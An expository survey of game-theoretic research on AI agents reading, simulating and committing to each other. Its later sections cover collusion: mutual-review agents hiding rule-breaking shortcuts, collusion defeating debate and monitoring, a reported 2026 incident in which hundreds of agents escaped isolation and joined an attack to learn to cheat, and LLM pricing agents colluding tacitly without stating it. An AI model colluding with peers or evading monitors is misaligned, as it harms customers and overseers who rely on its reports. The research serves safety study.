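The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that can verify each other's commitments only after a delay, so each locks in a demand for 60% of a resource. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two demands turned out to conflict. But if the other AI expected this, it could safely demand more, so each may prefer a commitment it can't drop.

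Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a slower method, modelled on disarmament. The agents take turns giving up options, and each checks that its partner has taken the previous step before taking its own. This keeps them from locking in conflicting demands during a delay. But it works only if neither agent would gain by stopping partway, and some games have no sequence of steps that meets this condition.

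### When one agent can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can read the other, and has to pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without more information, Alice keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

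Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do, and the AI can't tell the simulation from the real interaction. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would trust it without paying to simulate it, and the company would then do better with an AI that steals. In equilibrium, the AI steals 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. Trusting it without simulating costs her an average of $7,000 in stolen savings, the same as the fee. The company earns $25,000 if the AI cooperates and has a one-in-six chance of $150,000 if it steals, which is worth the same on average. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, although walking away is still an equilibrium.

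A lower fee makes the AI more honest. With a fee of $1,000, the AI defects only 1% of the time. A lower fee doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends on the company's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player, meaning that both players would gain if that player could visibly commit to a move. If simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

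This depends on the simulation revealing the AI's exact move. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy may reveal only how likely each move is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation then fails in a similar trust game, where cooperation earns each side $20,000 and the AI's owner can steal $100,000. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that lets her at least break even. The owner therefore does best with an AI that cooperates only five times in six. Trusting that AI earns Alice nothing on average, so she couldn't recover the fee, and she walks away.

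Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the AI partially, for a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. The owner must then have the AI cooperate at least about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust. Both sides can profit if the simulation is cheap.

In other games, simulation harms the player that uses it. The table shows an example from the 2023 paper, with the reader's payoff first.

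| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better by choosing left, so the reader chooses down and gets 2. If the reader can simulate for free, the other player can choose right, knowing the reader will see this and choose up. The reader then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Declining to simulate wouldn't help the reader, because up is its best reply to right. The left-down equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but disappears if someone pays the reader to simulate.

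Paying one player in Chicken to simulate the other has a similar effect. The only equilibrium left is the one in which the simulated player dares, so the simulating player gets 1. With these payoffs, the simulating player can't gain from the change, since even randomising would have earned it 1.5.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two partners could each earn 100 from a joint business, and the first would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The second won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if the second can easily simulate the first's choice of password, stealing becomes safe. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing. A simulation that revealed only the probability of each password would do no harm here. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that less revealing simulation can be better when cooperation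 depends on privacy.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Keeping secrets can prevent agreement. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One offers to divide the territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the other's army is probably weak, it offers less than a country with a strong army would accept, and the other country fights if its army is strong.

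A player with good news can often solve this problem by proving that the news is true. Silence then looks like bad news, so other players reveal more too. But in this example, inspectors who assessed the army would also discover a weak point that their own country could attack. The strong country therefore refuses inspection and goes to war, even though it could prove its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that reveals a player's private information only to players whose devices will also reveal theirs and carry out an agreed plan. Here, the plan would be to divide the territory and not attack the weak point. If a player has any other device, the commitment device reveals nothing to that player and punishes them. A seller's agent could likewise reveal its lowest price only to a buyer's agent that is bound to reveal its highest price and trade at the midpoint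 between the two.

They prove a folk theorem like Kalai and colleagues'. With such devices, players can reach any average payoffs they could achieve together, as long as each gets at least what it could secure, given what it knows about itself, if the others punished it without revealing their own private information. Earlier theory also required that no player could gain by lying about its private information. Verified disclosure removes this requirement, so the players can reach efficient deals that would otherwise be impossible.

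The devices in this proof recognise only particular partners, much like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a more flexible program, based on Oesterheld's simulation program. If it stops simulating 1% of the time and simply discloses and cooperates, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by cheating. The program hides how deep in the chain of simulations each copy is, so no partner can tell a simulation from the real game.

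An agent that shares its program could leak the secrets the program is meant to protect. Agents could keep private data separate from the shared code, or send copies of themselves into a secure environment that deletes everything if a copy tries to take out forbidden information. They would still have to prove that the code they shared is the code they run.

### Making conflict less harmful

Conditional disclosure doesn't determine which deal the agents should choose. According to *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players in Chicken may not even agree that tossing a coin to decide who yields is an improvement. If each expects the other to yield, both would rather play without the coin toss. Each also has a reason to claim, when bargaining, that they expect the other to yield.

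A safe Pareto improvement avoids the dispute by changing the game so that nobody ends up worse off than in the original, however the players would have played it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default, both representatives have armies.

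| Own payoff, other country's payoff | Other side demands | Other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries forbid both representatives to raise an army, but reward them as if clashing demands still gave each side −3. The representatives' rewards are the same as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are unchanged. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives the same instructions, because a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion.

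The countries don't need to know how likely war was. For example, if each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the change removes a 1-in-16 chance of war and raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The main assumption is that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The assumption could fail if they know that a clash is now harmless and become more willing to risk one.

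A surrogate goal is a related method for dealing with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about both threats equally.

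Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in 101 scenarios with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models. Fine-tuning made the models respond to both kinds of threat in much the same way, as did using separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. Both methods worked much better than describing the goal in the prompt. With separate prompts, the model also responds without being told that the real threat is harmless. If it were told, it might give in less often, and Alice would do better to threaten Bob with the adverts.

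The Chicken game at the start of this section has no harmless alternative to a crash, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how an outsider can help. Each agent writes down "dare" or "yield" and then plays that move, unless both write "dare". In that case, both must yield and pay the outsider the 2 that each receives. Each still ends up with 0, so their incentives are unchanged. The agents sell the outsider the right to this money in advance. If each writes "dare" half the time, the outsider has a one-in-four chance of receiving 4, so the right is worth 1. Selling it for 1 and splitting the proceeds raises each agent's average payoff from 1.5 to 2.

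Safe Pareto improvements can create problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents may make greater demands if they expect a clash to be less harmful, so their partners may refuse to take part. Agents can also disagree about which improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that keep their original demands and, only after a clash, look for an outcome better for both. It identifies conditions under which each agent would choose such a program, but those conditions include assumptions about what agents believe and can verify.

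### What decides whether reading helps

When only one agent can read the other and respond, both can benefit if trust is the only obstacle, but the reader can also exploit its partner, as DupocBot exploits CupodBot. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a more capable agent is better able to find a flaw in its partner's policy and build a strategy to exploit it.

If both agents can read each other, this imbalance disappears, but the order in which they commit can matter. In Chicken, an agent gains by committing to dare before its partner commits. The order matters less when the agents don't care which cooperative outcome they reach. If one driver visibly commits to keeping left, an oncoming driver who is happy with either side of the road benefits as much as the first driver does.

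All of this assumes that the display is genuine. Suppose that in Chicken, a fraction f of the agents that claim to be committed to daring would yield if challenged. A reader that dares gets 3f on average, compared with 1 for yielding. If more than a third of the claims are bluffs, readers do better by daring, and they crash into the agents whose commitments are real.

An agent can also build a reputation for honesty when little is at stake and then depart from it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) analysed 21 simulated nuclear crises involving a Claude model. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% of the time at middle levels, where it escalated further than it had signalled in 70% of cases. GPT-5.2's opponents, by contrast, learned to expect restraint. An agent with that reputation may be unable to make credible threats, even if it is perfectly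 readable.

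## When does mutual understanding become collusion?

When agents understand each other well enough to cooperate, their cooperation may harm those outside their game, as collusion between two sellers harms their customers.

### Agents that check each other

Suppose a company has two AI agents write software and review each other's code. Each has taken a shortcut that breaks the company's rules, and each can report the other or stay silent. An agent earns credit for reporting, but loses more than that credit if the other reports it. The payoffs can be the same as in the swap, with silence as the cooperative move. If both cooperate, the company doesn't find out about either shortcut.

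Some safety methods rely on agents to challenge each other, for example by having two models debate in front of a judge or having one model monitor another. These methods fail if the agents collude. Duclaux and colleagues found that the programs in their experiments cooperated fully only above certain levels of transparency, so they argue that designers should control what agents meant to challenge each other can learn about each other.

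Their theorem about undetectable deviations suggests a more specific measure, making it possible to replace one agent with a lookalike that reports. Mutual silence then can't be an equilibrium, at least in a single meeting without randomising. A confidential channel for reports wouldn't be enough, because it hides a report only after the agent has made it. The other agent must also be unable to work out beforehand, from code or past tests, which kind of partner it has.

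The main weakness of the argument is that the evidence comes from eight short programs, which Duclaux and colleagues call toy programs. They expect the effect to appear in leading language models but haven't tested it there. With a neural network, a designer may not know what to hide. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that research into networks' internal workings could identify the features that let other agents predict what a network will do.

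The argument also assumes that each agent is tempted to report. An agent that cares enough about its partner's payoff will stay silent whatever it knows about its partner, so hiding information from it won't make it report.

Concern for other agents may have played a part in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but they communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that most joined in the hope of learning how to cheat on their assigned tasks. Many also wanted to help their "peers", and some gave up their own runs to obtain information for others, though several of these already expected to fail. METR didn't establish whether the agents cooperated because they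 were copies, and suggested only that their similarity might explain how easily they understood each other's terse messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the main model involved, and relied on AI to read most of the transcripts. Their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour.

### How pricing programs punish price cuts

Sellers can collude without reading each other's code, because they can see each other's prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

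100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither. A seller that undercuts its rival therefore wins many of the rival's customers, but not all of them.

If the sellers meet only once, the formula gives a single equilibrium, in which both charge about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.925 for each product. The table shows what the sellers earn at these prices, and what happens if one of them cuts its price from the monopoly level by the most profitable amount.

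| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A seller that cuts its price earns an extra 7.5 in that period. If the rival responds by charging 1.473 for one period before both return to the monopoly price, the seller loses 11.4. One period of punishment therefore makes the cut unprofitable, as long as the seller values profit in the next period at least two-thirds as much as profit now.

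In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to punish in this way. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run, given what the sellers charged recently. A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts its estimates to the results. Nobody told the programs to collude. Given enough time, they kept prices above the competitive level and responded to a price cut by lowering their prices, then raising them again over several periods. Such a program has only a record of which prices have paid off in which situations, with no separate model of itself or its rival.

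Other researchers doubted that such programs would matter in practice. They need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without extra training, so the first of these objections doesn't apply to them. Some companies, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI for pricing. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through prices.

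Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. The first stressed profit again, and the second noted that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.689 with the second prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were higher with the first prompt, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

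High prices alone don't prove the agents were colluding. Some pairs given the first prompt charged more than the monopoly price, which reduces both sellers' profits and looks more like a mistake. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the agents punished price cuts or expected their rivals to.

They found only mild punishment. When a rival lowered its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next period, and this reduction gradually faded. If the agents always responded this mildly, a cut from the monopoly price would still be profitable, because the seller would later lose less than half of what it had gained. The agents may respond more sharply to large cuts, or the expectation of a price war may do more to keep prices up than the punishment itself.

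To test whether that expectation mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes each time, but the erasure can't explain both effects, because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

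The agents also kept their prices up when they should have had less reason to. In 2025, Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the second prompt that profit now is always better than profit later. A seller who cares less about later profit has less reason to avoid a price war, so the instruction should have lowered prices. Instead, the average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Perhaps the instruction drew the model's attention to the future, even though it was meant to make future profit matter less.

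The problem persists with newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In CoopEval's pricing game, by contrast, newer models nearly always undercut each other when they met only once. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment met repeatedly, so they had future profits to protect. Fish and colleagues also point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

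### When sellers can read each other's algorithms

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015), the economist Bruno Salcedo studies a market in which each firm sets prices with an algorithm, and its rival may find out how that algorithm works. Firms commit to their algorithms for a while but can revise them from time to time. Salcedo proves that, under certain conditions, the firms' joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

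This result is stronger than those for program equilibrium, where mutual defection always remains possible, because the firms can revise their algorithms after reading each other's. Roughly speaking, a firm stuck with low prices can adopt an algorithm that would follow its rival to a higher price. The algorithm stays in place long enough for the rival to read it and respond, and the rival can then earn more by raising its own price.

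Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without reading each other's algorithms, so sellers don't need this ability to collude. But in Salcedo's model, it removes the chance that they will keep competing. This matters for rules that would make companies publish their pricing algorithms. The law firm Winston & Strawn, quoted by Fish and colleagues, advises companies against publishing such details because regulators could treat publication as a way of communicating with competitors.

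### Does being alike help agents collude?

Sellers that run on the same model might also choose the same price without paying attention to each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often such matches happen and how much they depend on incentives. They asked people and 16 language models to name something from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and some were rewarded for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two people, or two separate copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

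| Reward for | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% |

The first row shows similarity without any strategy. The other rows show that models also adjust to what they expect from their partner. For example, the number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when any number would do, but 78.8% when the models had to match.

This should make it easier for copies to settle on a common price without discussing it. Other forms of collusion require agents to do different things, such as dividing up customers or taking turns to win auctions. Copies are worse at this than people, and Sinishaw and colleagues' identical models also struggled to take different roles. But nobody in Ballestero and colleagues' games could gain at a partner's expense, so the results show only how well copies can coordinate, not whether they would undercut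 each other if they could profit from it.

The experiment also bears on the proposal to control what agents know about each other. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on how often they matched. Pairing different models had a larger effect, reducing agreement without incentives from 58% to 36%. In matching games, at least, how alike two agents are seems to matter more than what they are told about their similarity. Similarity scores had a much stronger effect in Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where models had to decide whether to trust their partner.

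Similarity creates another difficulty when agents check each other. Two copies may both stay silent about a fault because neither notices it, which harms the company just as much as collusion but isn't collusion. To tell the two apart, a designer could give each agent the same faulty work under different authors' names. An agent that never reports the fault probably doesn't notice it. Collusion is more likely if the agent reports the fault when the work carries a stranger's name but not when it carries its partner's.

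### Readable to partners or to overseers

So far, more openness between agents has mostly made collusion easier, but it could also prevent collusion if the people supervising the agents can read them. In the market above, each seller earns 11.4 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive one. If an authority reads the agents' plans, catches collusion with probability m in each period, and fines each seller an amount F, collusion becomes unprofitable once m × F is greater than 11.4. With a fine of 60, the authority would have to catch the sellers in about one period in five.

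This works only if the fine influences the decisions of the agent or its owner. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "The model did it" does not count as compliance. An owner who expects to be held responsible has a reason to read the agent's plans and change its prompt.

Overseers can read an agent's reasoning even when its partners can't. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could read every agent's notes, while its rival saw only its prices. The agents kept prices high even though they couldn't read each other's notes. But the experiment doesn't show whether oversight deters collusion, because nobody told the agents that anyone would read their notes or fine their owners. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident can't show this either, because METR read the agents' reasoning only afterward.

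Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Adding a sentence to the plans about avoiding one raised prices by 0.058 with the second prompt but only 0.020 with the first. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the first prompt were already avoiding price wars, usually without saying so in their plans. An overseer who searched the agents' notes for suspicious phrases would have missed most of this behavior. Rewinding the simulation and changing the notes revealed more, but a regulator could do that only with a working copy of the agent and its market.

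Asking the agent is easier but less reliable. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it said it wouldn't. They were asking a chatbot a general question, not asking one of their pricing agents to predict its own behavior, but a shop owner might well ask the same thing and feel reassured. The researchers didn't ask their agents to describe their own strategies, because earlier work had found language models unreliable at this. Agents can therefore keep prices high without being able to explain accurately to their owners how they do it.

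An overseer also has to be careful about what it publishes. Suppose a regulator certifies that a seller's agent never starts a price war. Customers might find this reassuring, but rivals would also learn that they can raise their prices without being undercut. The regulator could avoid this by keeping its findings confidential, although the public would then have to trust the regulator.

Partners and overseers are no longer distinct if the overseer is a copy of the agents it supervises. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts of the OpenAI incident, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. Using a different model should help, although Ballestero and colleagues found that different models gave the same answer more than twice as often as people did.

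A direct test could use Fish and colleagues' market with four groups of sellers. Rivals could read each other's plans in the first group, only an authority with the power to fine could read them in the second, both could in the third, and neither could in the fourth. If prices fell in the second group but not the third, the authority would have a good reason to keep the plans confidential. But sellers in all four groups would still see each other's prices, as in any market where customers can compare them.
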